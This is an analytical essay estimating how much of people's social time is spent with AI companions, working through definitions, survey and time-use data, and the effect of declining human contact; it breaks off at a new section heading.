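# How much of their social time people will spend with AI companions, and whether policy can set the share

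## What would it mean to spend 5%, 50% or 95% of social time with AI?

An AI companion is an AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. On Character.AI, a widely used service, people talk with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and personas they have written themselves. Other people find company in a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that they use mostly for tasks. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has asked whether people will spend 5%, 50% or 95% of their time with AI friends and partners.

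Ngo worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, and is now independent. In 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that relationships are what most people care about most deeply, and that he would not be surprised if romance looked fundamentally different in the future. He has since written fiction about this, including *The Gentle Romance*, a short story about a man and his AI assistant. The podcast interview *Life After AGI* (2025) covers AI companions, the decline of marriage, and political control, which bears on whether people could choose the share at all. He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that he expects AI to change people's lives mostly on the social side, though he thinks of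 AI and human partners more as complements than as rivals.

The share of social time a person spends with AI depends so much on the total it is measured against that the same ordinary day can come out at 7% or 50%.

### The AI share

Let A be the time a person spends with AI for the sake of its company, and H the time that person spends with other people for the sake of theirs. Together they make up the person's social time. The AI share is then

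AI share = A / (A + H)

Neither term includes sleep, paid work or errands. "Company" still needs a definition for cases where one party is a machine. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes companionship as a bond resembling those people have with family, friends and romantic partners. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot users, defines companionship use by the kind of interaction, as emotional or interpersonal engagement rather than productivity, entertainment or curiosity. The second definition is more practical for counting minutes. Someone who spends ten minutes telling a chatbot about a bad day has had ten minutes of company, whether or not any bond exists.

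The percentages could instead refer to waking time, which is perhaps the most natural reading of the question. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in personal care activities averaged 9.8 hours per day* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 9.8 hours a day on personal care in 2025, including sleep and grooming. That leaves 14.2 hours, a reasonable estimate of waking time, and 5% of it is 43 minutes.

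Even 5% of waking time is a lot compared with how long people spend socialising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), based on phone interviews with about 6,100 people about their previous day, puts socialising and communicating at an average of 35 minutes a day. Someone who socialised for that long and spent another 43 minutes with an AI companion would be spending 5% of their waking time with AI, and 55% of their social time. Two forecasters could therefore describe the same life with Ngo's lowest figure, 5%, and his middle one, 50%, if one measured waking time and the other social time.

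A hypothetical day shows the spread. Someone spends an hour with an AI companion, an hour talking with friends, and an hour watching television beside her family, mostly in silence. She spends another two hours talking with people for other reasons, such as working, shopping, or arranging who will collect the children.

| Denominator | Minutes in it | Share that is AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Social time (A + H) | 120 | 50% |
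| Leisure spent in company | 180 | 33% |
| All conversation | 240 | 25% |
| All waking time | 852 | 7% |

Each of the other possible denominators has some use. Waking time is easy to measure, but the share changes when people work longer hours, even if their friendships stay the same. Leisure in company includes time spent in silence, which many couples would count as time together, and it is fairly easy to estimate because the American interviewers ask who else was in the room. All conversation seems closest to what a chatbot offers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects only the main activity at each moment, so talk while washing up is recorded as housework and the data give no total for conversation. The numerator would also have to include exchanges such as asking a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet, since those are conversation too.

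A/(A+H) fits Ngo's question best because it compares time with AI friends and partners to time with human ones and excludes the rest of the day. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which minutes count as social.

### Which minutes count

The American figure of 35 minutes leaves out meals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts all eating and drinking in a separate category, whether people eat alone or with others, so dinner with friends doesn't count as socialising. If half an hour of the day's eating is social, H rises from 35 minutes to 65, and an hour a day becomes a reasonable round number for the calculations below.

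Phone calls, video calls and messages between friends also belong in H, though researchers often leave them out. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed Character.AI users for about a year and measured human interaction as time spent with people in person. That measure was sensible for testing whether chatbots crowd out face-to-face contact. It would be misleading as the H in an AI share, because the share would then count typed conversation with AI but not with people. A teenager who spends an hour with an AI companion, an hour with friends in person and an hour messaging friends has an AI share of 33% if the messages count and 50% if they do not.

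A excludes work with AI for the same reason that H excludes work with colleagues. A programmer may spend eight hours directing a team of AI agents, and none of that time counts toward A, even if she names them and grows fond of them. If she then spends ten minutes telling one of them about her divorce, those ten minutes count.

This means sorting episodes rather than products or users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. Of those who had turned to AI for company or support, 68% had used general-purpose AI and only 5% a product designed for companionship, so a count limited to companion apps would miss most of them. Sorting by user also fails, because many people use chatbots in more than one way. Of the 331 people in the study by Zhang and colleagues who were still using chatbots at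 the end, 153 had described more than one kind of use at the start, and 180 did so a year later. The researchers first had participants pick a single main reason for using chatbots. The answers showed how often reasons went together, so the follow-up let people rate companionship, productivity, entertainment and curiosity separately.

How to count group chats that include an AI is a matter of convention. It follows from the definition that the time should be classified by whose company the person came for. Four friends who let a chatbot into their group chat to settle arguments are spending time with each other, so the time counts as H. If they gather in a chat room mainly to play out a story with an AI character, it counts as A. When it is impossible to tell, an even split is as reasonable as any other. The convention can matter. For someone who spends an hour with people, an hour with AI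 and half an hour in mixed chat, the AI share is 40% if the mixed time counts as H, 60% if it counts as A and 50% if it is split evenly.

Someone may message an AI companion during dinner with other people. When a respondent reports doing two things at once, the American interviewers ask which was the main activity, and if the respondent cannot say, they record the one mentioned first. This rule counts the dinner toward H and leaves out the messages, while an evening of conversation with an AI counts toward A even if a spouse is sitting nearby. No minute counts twice, which keeps the share between 0 and 100%. But the rule misses brief, scattered exchanges, which probably make up much of chatbot use.

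Time when an AI is merely switched on should not count either. A questionnaire in *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (2026) asks how long people spend on AI companionship each day, with answers from about 0 minutes to more than 6 hours, and tells them to exclude time when the program runs in the background. That instruction will matter more as assistants move into glasses and earphones, because a device that listens for fourteen hours and speaks for five minutes provides at most five minutes of company.

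### The arithmetic of the three levels

If human company stays fixed at H and the AI share is s (written as a fraction), the AI time needed is

A = H × s / (1 − s)

At 5%, a person spends one minute with AI for every 19 with people, and at 95% they spend 19 minutes with AI for every one with people. For each level, the table shows how much time a person would spend with AI if they spent an hour with people, or the official American average. It also shows how each level would divide a fixed three hours of social time.

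| AI share | AI time beside 60 minutes with people | AI time beside 35 minutes with people | Division of three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 3 minutes | about 2 minutes | 9 minutes AI, 171 minutes people |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 35 minutes | 90 minutes each |
| 95% | 19 hours | about 11 hours | 171 minutes AI, 9 minutes people |

The steps between these levels are very unequal. For someone who has an hour of human company a day, going from 5% to 50% takes about 57 more minutes with AI, while going from 50% to 95% takes another 18 hours, which is longer than a waking day. Someone who kept that hour with people and spent every other waking minute with an AI companion, leaving no time for work, cooking or being alone, would reach 93%. Under the narrower figure of 35 minutes of human company a day, 95% fits into a waking day and leaves two and a half hours for everything else.

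So human contact has to collapse for anyone to reach 95%, because adding AI to a normal social life isn't enough. A forecast of 95% is mainly a forecast about H, and anyone who makes it should explain why people would stop seeing each other.

For someone with three hours of social time a day, 5% is nine minutes. A man might spend them telling an AI companion about his morning while he waits for the bus. The companion would matter to him about as much as a neighbour he likes, and he would still have supper with his household, call his brother and go for a drink with a friend.

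At 50%, a person spends as much social time with AI as with everyone they know combined. A married man might talk with an AI companion over breakfast, on the way to work and for an hour before sleep, and spend ninety minutes of the evening with his wife and children. Someone who lives alone might reach the same share by talking with AI on weeknights and seeing friends at the weekend.

Someone who spends 95% of their social time with AI has nine minutes a day left for people. That is about an hour a week, enough for one coffee with a friend, compared with some twenty hours with AI. They may still work in a busy shop and talk with customers all day, which doesn't count as social time here. But they can hardly be living in a family that eats together and enjoys it.

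The share also leaves out how much company a person has in total. Ten minutes with an AI companion and ten with a friend make 50%, and so do two hours with each. The share can rise even if people don't spend more time with AI, because they may be spending less time with each other. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports from the American survey that people aged 15 to 24 went from an hour a day of socialising to 35 minutes over twenty years. Ten minutes of AI company would be 14% of social time when added to that hour, and 22% when added to the 35 minutes.

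### What an average can hide

Ngo's question is about people in general, so any answer will probably be an average, which can be badly misleading here. Suppose a hundred people each have three hours of social time a day. If each of them spends nine minutes of it with AI, the average share is 5%, and their social lives have hardly changed. If instead ninety-five of them never use AI for company and the other five spend 95% of their social time with it, the average is about the same, at 4.75%, but those five have almost no human company left.

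The result also depends on how the shares are averaged. If the five heavy users still spend 171 minutes a day with AI and 9 with people, but the other ninety-five have only an hour of company a day, all of it human, the average of the hundred personal shares is still 4.75%. Pooling everyone's minutes before dividing raises AI's share to 13%, because the heavy users socialize for three times as long as the others. The pooled figure is the right measure of how much of a society's social time is spent with AI. Neither figure shows how many people spend most of their social time with AI, which requires counting the people above some level, such as 50%.

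Data from single days make personal shares look more extreme than they are, so measuring a person's share takes at least a week of records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics interviews each person about one day, and on an average day in 2025 only 30% of people socialised as a main activity. The 35-minute average includes everyone who did none, so those who did some averaged nearly two hours. A woman who sees her friends every Saturday would have an AI share of 100% in the data if her interview covered a Tuesday when her only social time was ten minutes of messaging a companion.

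AI's share of social time may well vary widely between people. Ngo said on Hsu's podcast that he expects some communities to keep to a life they find familiar, as the Amish do, while others change a great deal, and he thinks a good future would look like that too. A single average across such communities would describe almost nobody. The British survey already shows a milder form of this variation. In the past year, 33% of adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Heavy users of AI in general were eleven times as likely as others to have sought it out for these purposes.

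## How much time do people spend with AI companions now?

About a third of young people have used AI as a companion, but the share who do so every day could be much smaller. In the summer of 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Japan, Brazil and Australia. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the same survey, gives the sample size as 15,925.

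Gault first describes the 33% as young people who have an AI companion, and later as young people who have used AI as one. The second description fits the other results better, because the 33% comes from a list of uses in which 82% had looked up information and 68% had asked for advice. A student who once spent an evening chatting with ChatGPT could truthfully say she had used it for company without considering it a companion. The 33% is therefore best read as the share who have ever used AI this way, and the share with a lasting AI friendship is probably much lower.

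Gallup also asked how often people use AI for any purpose. In the United States, Canada and Britain, only about 20% of these young people use AI at least once a day, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Daily use is higher in Japan and Italy, at around 35%, and in Brazil, at almost 40%. So at most about a fifth of young people in the three English-speaking countries could be turning to AI for company every day, and the real proportion must be a good deal lower, since information and advice are much more common reasons to use a chatbot.

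Most of the young people who use AI for company also have human friends. Only about 7% of the sample had no strong in-person friendship, so even if all of them had used AI as a companion, they would make up about a fifth of those who had. Век's *Исследование* (2026), another Russian account, adds that 41% rated their in-person friendship as high in support and closeness. Ratings of AI companions varied far more by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was medium.

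### Other surveys of teenagers

In September 2026, Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, published a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third said they had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. That share is close to Gallup's, but the match may be partly luck, because saying you have an AI companion is a stronger claim than saying you have used AI as one.

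The best-known earlier survey gave much higher figures. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families on media, asked teenagers about AI companions. Its announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, led with the 72% who had ever tried one. Regular users made up 52%, and the journalist Hannah Nightingale reports that 13% used one every day, so most regular users did not use one daily.

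The 72% also includes much use that isn't for company. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers what they used the companions for, 33% said social interaction and relationships, while 46% said they used or saw them as a tool or program. A few months later, in autumn 2025, Pew Research Center asked Americans aged 13 to 17 what they had ever used chatbots for. Its report, *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), found that 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

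The gap between 72% and 16% comes mostly from what each organisation asked. Common Sense Media described AI companions to teenagers as "digital friends", a phrase that a teenager might apply to any talkative chatbot, and counted anyone who had used one. Pew counted a particular activity, which is closer to social time as defined here, so its figures deserve more weight. Because the surveys measure different things, they also can't show a trend. Common Sense Media's 33% in 2025 and Gallup's 33% in 2026 come from different ages, countries and questions, so the match isn't evidence that use has levelled off.

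### Adults

Adult surveys vary just as widely, but here most of the disagreement disappears once the definitions match. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that only 4% said they ever used chatbots for companionship. It also found that 10% used them for emotional support or advice, including one in five adults under 30. Three months later, Elon University's poll *The Rise of AI Companions* counted 27% of online American adults as "AI companion users". This poll is separate from the study of chatbot users with the same title mentioned earlier.

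Elon's 27% includes anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Two of these, getting advice on personal matters and talking about feelings, are borderline cases of companionship, and a third was entertainment. Of that group, two thirds had used AI for entertainment, while only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat.

Multiplying these out gives percentages of all online adults, which can be compared with Pew's. About 5% had turned to AI when lonely, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. About 10% had asked it for advice on personal matters, the same as Pew's figure for emotional support or advice. Between 2% and 3% had used it for romantic chat. The two polls largely agree, and the 27% is mainly a result of counting a wide range of uses.

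Under Elon's broad definition, which includes using AI for personal matters, companion users were surprisingly about as common among people aged 30 to 49 (38%) as among those aged 18 to 29 (36%). The share fell sharply after 50, to 17%, and was 14% among those over 65. Companion use was also more common among frequent chatbot users. *The Rise of AI Companions* classes 66% of daily chatbot users as companion users, compared with 30% of those who use a chatbot a few times a year.

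Daily use for company is even less common. Of Elon's companion users, 36% used a chatbot every day for any purpose, which is about 10% of online adults, but on most days many of them were presumably using it for something other than company. In the British survey described earlier, 4% reported daily use for company.

| Survey | Who | Any use for company | More frequent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Gault | ages 15–22, 16 countries | 33% as a companion | at most 20% daily in the US, Britain and Canada (AI for any purpose) |
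| Common Sense Media, in Nightingale | US teenagers | 72% ever; 33% for social interaction | 52% regularly, 13% daily |
| Pew Research Center | US, ages 13–17 | 16% casual conversation; 12% emotional support or advice | – |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | 4% companionship; 10% emotional support or advice | – |
| *The Rise of AI Companions* | US online adults | 27% broadly; about 5% when lonely | at most 10% daily (AI for any purpose) |
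| British survey | UK adults | 33% in the past year | 8% weekly, 4% daily |

The companies' own user counts are an even worse measure of time spent. Microsoft's XiaoIce has had more than 660 million users since 2014, and Snapchat's My AI has over 150 million, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025). A cumulative count like XiaoIce's includes everyone who used it once and never came back.

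### Why chat logs give a much smaller number

Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sorted 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for seeking information and 23.9% for writing. Anthropic's study of emotional conversations with Claude, by McCain and colleagues (2025), found a similar share. *AI friends too cheap to meter*, a jasmi.news essay on why people grow attached to chatbots, summarizes the two companies' research as showing that emotional and companionship use makes up 2–3% of conversations.

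The surveys and the logs can both be right, because surveys measure the share of people who use AI for company and logs measure the share of conversations that are for company. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 33 of them have one of those conversations because they feel lonely. A survey would find that 33% had used AI for company, while the logs would show 33 such conversations out of 5,000, or 0.7%.

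For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users for an experiment in giving up AI, and collected both their conversation histories and their questionnaire answers. About 80% of the participants had used AI for social purposes at some point, but only 3.2% of the conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. So a gap as large as the one between Gallup's survey and OpenAI's logs can appear even when both measures cover the same people.

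The sample may somewhat understate how much people use AI for company. Everyone in it had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who talks to ChatGPT every night as her closest friend would be less likely to accept that offer than someone who uses it to draft emails.

Sorting conversations by topic misses some companionship too. If a widower talks about old films with ChatGPT for an hour because the house is quiet, he is using it for company, but a program that sorts his messages by subject will probably file them under information. The program may also count a practical request as companionship. Someone who asks how to word a message to her sister is discussing a relationship, but may only want the wording. The first mistake probably affects more minutes of use, because people who come for company have a reason to keep talking.

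The other main reason for the gap is that the logs leave out some users and apps. OpenAI excluded minors from its study, and neither company's logs include conversations on Character.AI or Replika, where the most devoted users probably are. Although the 2–3% figure is a good guide to what adults do with general-purpose assistants, it is a poor measure of how much people use AI for companionship overall.

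### From users to minutes

Calculating AI's share of social time requires minutes, which these percentages don't give. The two kinds of evidence allow two separate estimates for adults. The first starts from people who say they use AI for company. It uses the British figures for how often they do so, counting daily users within the 8% who do so weekly, and assumes a length of time for each kind of use.

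| Group | Share of adults | Assumed time with AI for company | Minutes a day, averaged over all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4% | 30 minutes a day | 1.2 |
| Weekly but not daily | 4% | 30 minutes a week | 0.2 |
| Less often | 25% | 20 minutes a month | 0.2 |
| Never in the past year | 67% | none | 0 |

Before rounding, the total is about a minute and a half a day. Assuming an hour of human company a day, as earlier, AI companions account for about 2.5% of everyone's pooled social time.

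The shares in the table come from a survey, but the times are guesses, and the guess for daily users matters most. If they average ten minutes instead of thirty, the AI share is about 1%; if they average an hour, it is over 4%. The amount of human company matters nearly as much. Using the official figure of 35 minutes, which excludes meals, raises the AI share from 2.5% to about 4%, while assuming 90 minutes, to include phone calls and messages, lowers it to under 2%. If daily users average an hour with AI and human company is 35 minutes, the share is 7%, about as high as these inputs can reasonably go. Applying British frequencies to American social time adds some error, though probably less than the guesses do.

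The second estimate starts from the logs. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 24% of adults used a chatbot every day for any purpose, 25% used one less often and 51% never did. Zhao and colleagues included only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day in their study, so a reasonable guess is half an hour a day for daily users and three minutes for less frequent users. That averages to about eight minutes a day across all adults, including those who never use a chatbot. If 3.2% of that time is spent on company, the average is about 15 seconds a day per adult.

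Dedicated companion apps add to this total. About 2% of online adults, or 8% of Elon's companion users, had used Character.AI in the past six months. If a quarter of them spent an hour a day on it, that would add about 19 seconds per adult per day, more than the time spent with general-purpose assistants for company. The total would then be a little over half a minute a day, and AI's share of social time just under 1%.

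So the average AI share among British and American adults is probably between 1% and 2.5%. The higher estimate is probably too high, because people who told the British researchers that they used AI for emotional support may have been counting quick requests for advice. The lower one is probably too low, because it misses conversations like the widower's. Even the higher estimate is only half of Ngo's 5%. If adults averaged an hour of human company a day and everyone else's AI use stayed as in the table, the 4% who turn to AI daily would each have to spend about 70 minutes a day on it to bring the average to 5%.

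Teenagers may be closer. Common Sense Media found that 13% used a companion daily. If each of them spent the same half hour, the average across all teenagers is about four minutes a day. There is no agreed figure for how long teenagers spend with people. Hannah Nightingale reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which Americans aged 18 to 34 said they spent 11.2 hours a week with friends, or 96 minutes a day. That is nearly three times the 35 minutes of socialising that people aged 15 to 24 report in time diaries, probably because people estimating a week with friends include meals, films and football. If teenagers spend 96 minutes a day with people, the AI share of their social time is about 4%, and if they spend an hour, it is 6%. But many of the daily users saw their companion as a tool. If only half used it for company, the share drops to 2% or 3%.

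### Heavy users

In the first estimate, the 4% of adults who turn to AI for company daily account for nearly four fifths of all the time spent with it that way. This share assumes that daily users average half an hour, but it would stay above half even if they averaged only ten minutes.

Some direct evidence suggests that use is concentrated, though it concerns ChatGPT rather than the companion apps. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed over three million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. They also ran a 28-day trial with 981 people, who had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. AI Frontiers reports that the heaviest users sent four times as many messages as the comparison group. The top tenth of users by time spent were more than twice as likely as the bottom tenth to seek emotional support from ChatGPT, and almost three times as likely to feel distress if it was unavailable.

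People can use ChatGPT heavily and get little company from it. Someone who uses it for two hours a day, in conversations like those Zhao and colleagues collected, gets about four minutes of company from it. If they also spend an hour a day with people, their AI share is 6%. Someone who spends the same two hours with a romantic partner on Character.AI, and the same hour with people, has an AI share of 67%.

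For people of the second kind, the share depends on both how long they talk to the AI and how much human company they have.

| AI company a day | With 60 minutes of human company | With 35 minutes | With 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 63% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 77% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 87% | 94% |

A devoted user might spend two hours a day with an AI companion, but this is a guess, and anything from one to four hours would be unsurprising. Across that range, most combinations of assumptions put the AI share of the user's social time between 50% and 90%, which is already at or above Ngo's middle figure.

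The number of adults above 50% is harder to estimate. Among people with an hour of human company a day, reaching 50% takes an hour with AI. Only some of the 4% can be spending that long, so 1% or 2% is a fair guess. But a person with five minutes of human company passes 50% after six minutes with a chatbot. In the same Gallup poll, 16% of Americans said they spent no time with friends in a typical week. Many of them have families, but some must have very little company at home too. A few of them may have a high AI share even though they barely use AI.

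Even among people who use AI for personal matters, few say they prefer it to people. In Elon's poll, 59% of companion users preferred to talk with friends or family, 27% valued both about equally, and 11% preferred to talk with AI. That last group makes up 3% of all online adults.

### What a forecast of users leaves open

The people in Elon's poll expect AI companionship to grow, and most also expect more social isolation and loneliness. These expectations don't include an estimate of how much time people will spend with AI. A forecast of the percentage of adults who will use AI for company every day by some date would be more exact. It would be useful and easy to check against a survey, but even if it were right, the share of social time spent with AI could still be almost anything.

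Suppose a forecaster expects 30% of adults to use AI companions daily, more than seven times the British figure, and human company stays at an hour a day. If the daily users spend ten minutes each, AI's share of everyone's social time is about 5%. At half an hour each it is 13%, and at two hours it is 38%. The same forecast of users therefore fits both Ngo's lowest figure and a share approaching his middle one.

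If every adult talked to an AI companion for ten minutes a day, AI companions' share of social time would be 14%. For the share to reach 50% with only 30% of adults taking part, each of those adults would need to spend three hours and twenty minutes a day with an AI companion, on top of whatever time they spend with people. A high average share therefore requires many users and either long sessions or less time with people. Surveys that ask only whether people have tried AI for company don't measure session length or changes in time spent with people.

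## Does weak contact between people push them towards AI company?

Weak contact with others probably pushes some people towards AI company, but contact has been falling far too slowly to give AI a high share of social time by itself.

The argument for a stronger effect starts from how little time people spend together. The average American has more than five hours of leisure a day and socialises for 35 minutes, so an hour with an AI companion could come almost entirely out of television and hardly reduce time with other people. Many people also want more connection than they have, and an AI companion offers some at any hour, without travel or waiting for someone else to be free. People with the least company should therefore take up AI companions most readily and use them longest, and if contact keeps falling, more people will have little company.

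People with five hours of leisure could already see each other much more than they do. They may want to, but their friends work different hours and live across town. Or they may prefer to watch television after work. In the first case, an AI companion avoids the problem because it needs no scheduling or travel. In the second, it has to be more appealing than television, and the shortage of human contact is poor evidence that people want an AI companion.

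### Zuckerberg's fifteen friends

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants meaningfully more, "something like 15". In response to the common worry that AI will replace contact in person, he said it probably wouldn't, because meeting in person is better in many ways, but that people often can't do it. Meta was developing lifelike avatars for video chats with an AI, so the company stood to gain if he was right.

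Zuckerberg named no survey. His first figure is a little low for close friends and much too low for friends in general. *The State of American Friendship* (Survey Center on American Life, 2021) found that 49% of Americans had three or fewer close friends, not counting relatives. *What does friendship look like in America?* (Pew Research Center, 2023) found that 8% had no close friends, 53% had between one and four, and 38% had five or more. If people with one to four close friends have two or three each, the overall average is above three. Both surveys asked about close friends, but Zuckerberg was talking about anyone a person would consider a friend, and most people have more of those.

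The figure of fifteen is harder to support. It resembles the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that someone can keep about fifteen people fairly close, but that is how many people can manage rather than how many they want. *The American Friendship Project* (Pennington, Hall and Holmstrom, 2024) asked Americans how satisfied they were with their friendships. About three quarters were content with how many friends they had, while roughly 40% wished they were closer to them. So there is unmet demand, but much of it is for more closeness with existing friends.

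People can also want more friends without wanting more hours of company. Spending an hour a week with each of fifteen friends separately would take more than two hours a day, nearly four times what Americans now spend socialising. Most people with fifteen friends presumably see several of them only a few times a year. Someone could therefore add an AI friend or two, as Zuckerberg expects, and barely change the share of their social time they spend with AI.

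### How far contact has fallen

Pandey reports that socialising in the United States fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day over twenty years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a figure of 41 minutes for 2015, so about four minutes of the fall came in the first decade and six in the second.

Over that second decade, the share of people who socialised on an average day dropped from 38% to 30%. Dividing the minutes by these percentages shows that those who did socialise spent about 108 minutes on it in 2015 and 115 in 2025. So people get together on fewer days, but for at least as long when they do. That pattern suits AI companions, because people can talk to one on an empty evening without cutting a visit short.

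Phone contact may have replaced some of the lost visits. These figures count only face-to-face contact as socialising. The Bureau records calls, texts, video chats and personal mail separately, at an average of 11 minutes a day, and this leaves out messages that people send while doing something else. The 2025 survey also lacks six weeks of interviews because of a government shutdown, but that can hardly explain a twenty-year decline.

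Socialising has fallen most among young people. Those aged 15 to 24 used to socialise for a third longer than the average American, and now they socialise no more than average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026), people aged 55 to 64 socialise for about 40 minutes a day and those over 65 for about 34. Yet Americans over 75 have 7.4 hours of leisure a day, more than any other age group. If spare time and little company were enough to create demand for AI companions, retired people would be the most likely customers.

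Kannan and Veazie (2023), in *US trends in social isolation, social engagement, and companionship*, used the same time diaries to measure how long Americans spent alone. The average rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019, and then to 333 in 2020, so half of the increase came in the first year of the pandemic. Time with friends in person fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. Many alarming accounts of American social life rely on these figures, which end in 2020.

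AI companions can't have caused most of the decline in contact between people, which was well under way before ChatGPT came out. Pandey lists smartphones, remote work, larger and more comfortable homes, food delivery, and the closing of libraries, cafés and churches as causes. Several of these make it easier to stay at home, which also makes an AI companion more convenient. Americans now spend 37 minutes a day on games and leisure computer use, up from 25 in 2015, and time with an AI companion would probably be counted in that category.

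Evidence from other countries is less consistent, and little of it measures social time in minutes. *National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a study of Sweden, found no significant change in isolation since 2002 in men or women. Loneliness, tracked from 1992 to 2021, was stable among women and may have fallen slightly among men. *Global Trends and Disparities in Social Isolation* (2025) notes that isolation rose in several countries during the pandemic, but that researchers know relatively little about worldwide trends. A global forecast shouldn't assume that other countries are following the US trend.

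### Isolation, loneliness and friendship

Loneliness can rise while social isolation falls, so less contact doesn't necessarily mean more loneliness. *Changes in social isolation and loneliness prevalence during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports surveys of Japanese people in 2020 and 2021. The share who were socially isolated fell from 27.4% to 22.7%, while average loneliness rose from 5.03 to 5.86 on a scale from 3 to 12. In 2021, 16% of women were isolated compared with 30% of men, yet women were lonelier. These were unusual years, when people may have missed particular friends or feared for their families even as contact recovered, but the amount of contact people had was still a poor guide to whether they wanted more.

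The argument for AI companions depends on people wanting company, but time diaries only record who is without it. A woman with a full house and an unhappy marriage may have far more reason to talk to a chatbot in the evening than a man who lives alone and likes it.

The World Health Organization's *From Loneliness to Social Connection* (2025) estimates that about one in six people worldwide is lonely. Loneliness is most common among teenagers and young adults, and it affects 24% of people in low-income countries, about twice the share in high-income ones. The report also estimates that up to a third of older people and a quarter of adolescents are socially isolated. Older people are therefore at least as isolated as the young but less lonely, and in Elon University's poll they were much less likely to use AI companions. That fits the idea that people turn to AI because they feel lonely rather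 than because they are alone, but it isn't strong evidence, because older people use chatbots less for everything.

Friendship has probably declined less than people often say. The Survey Center on American Life found that 12% of Americans had no close friends in 2021, compared with 3% in a 1990 Gallup poll. But Gallup interviewed people by phone, while the 2021 respondents filled in a form online, where it is easier to admit to having no friends. The 2021 survey also took place during the pandemic. Pew found that 8% had no close friends in 2023, which suggests a smaller change, though the difference may also partly reflect Pew's different sample.

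An earlier report of growing isolation had a similar weakness. In *Social Isolation in America* (2006), McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears reported that the share of Americans who had nobody to discuss important matters with rose from 10% in 1985 to about a quarter in 2004. Paik and Sanchagrin (2013) reanalyzed the data and found that a few interviewers had recorded implausibly many people with no confidants. Naming a confidant led to further questions, so an interviewer could save time by recording none. Excluding those interviewers removed much of the increase.

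Time together can fall sharply while the number of friends stays the same. Two friends who go from meeting weekly to meeting monthly still call each other close friends, but they spend about a quarter as much time together. That lowers H, which raises the AI share of anyone who uses AI for company. It doesn't mean that either friend wants an AI friend. In Gallup's survey of young people in 16 countries, about 93% had a strong in-person friendship.

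### What falling contact does to the AI share

The table shows how much the AI share rises when people see less of each other and time with AI stays the same. The middle column assumes a minute and a half of AI company a day, the higher of the last section's two estimates for the average adult. The right-hand column is for someone who talks to a companion for half an hour a day.

| Time with people per day | AI share at 1.5 minutes of AI company | AI share at 30 minutes |
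|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2.4% | 33% |
| 45 minutes | 3.2% | 40% |
| 35 minutes | 4.1% | 46% |
| 20 minutes | 7.0% | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 13.0% | 75% |

The second and third rows show the average time Americans spent socialising twenty years ago and now. If AI companions had existed throughout, the fall in socialising alone would have raised their share of the average adult's social time from 3.2% to 4.1%.

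To see how much more it could do, it helps to rewrite the formula as a ratio:

s / (1 − s) = A / H

The ratio of AI time (A) to human time (H) doubles if H halves or A doubles. If people spend an hour a day with other people and a minute and a half with AI, the ratio is 1 to 40. An AI share of 50% requires a ratio of 1 to 1, so if AI time never changed, human company would have to fall to a minute and a half a day. American socialising has been shrinking by about 22% every twenty years, and at that rate the fall would take nearly three centuries. Among young people the decline has been about 42% every twenty years, and at that rate it would take around 140 years.

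The decline in socialising alone therefore doesn't justify forecasting a share of 50%, because time with AI would also have to grow many times over. But for someone who already talks to an AI companion every day, losing human company can raise the share a lot. A person who spends half an hour a day with an AI and an hour with people, including forty minutes with friends from work, has an AI share of 33%. If they retire and lose those forty minutes, their share rises to 60% with no change in their AI use.

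### Who takes up AI companions

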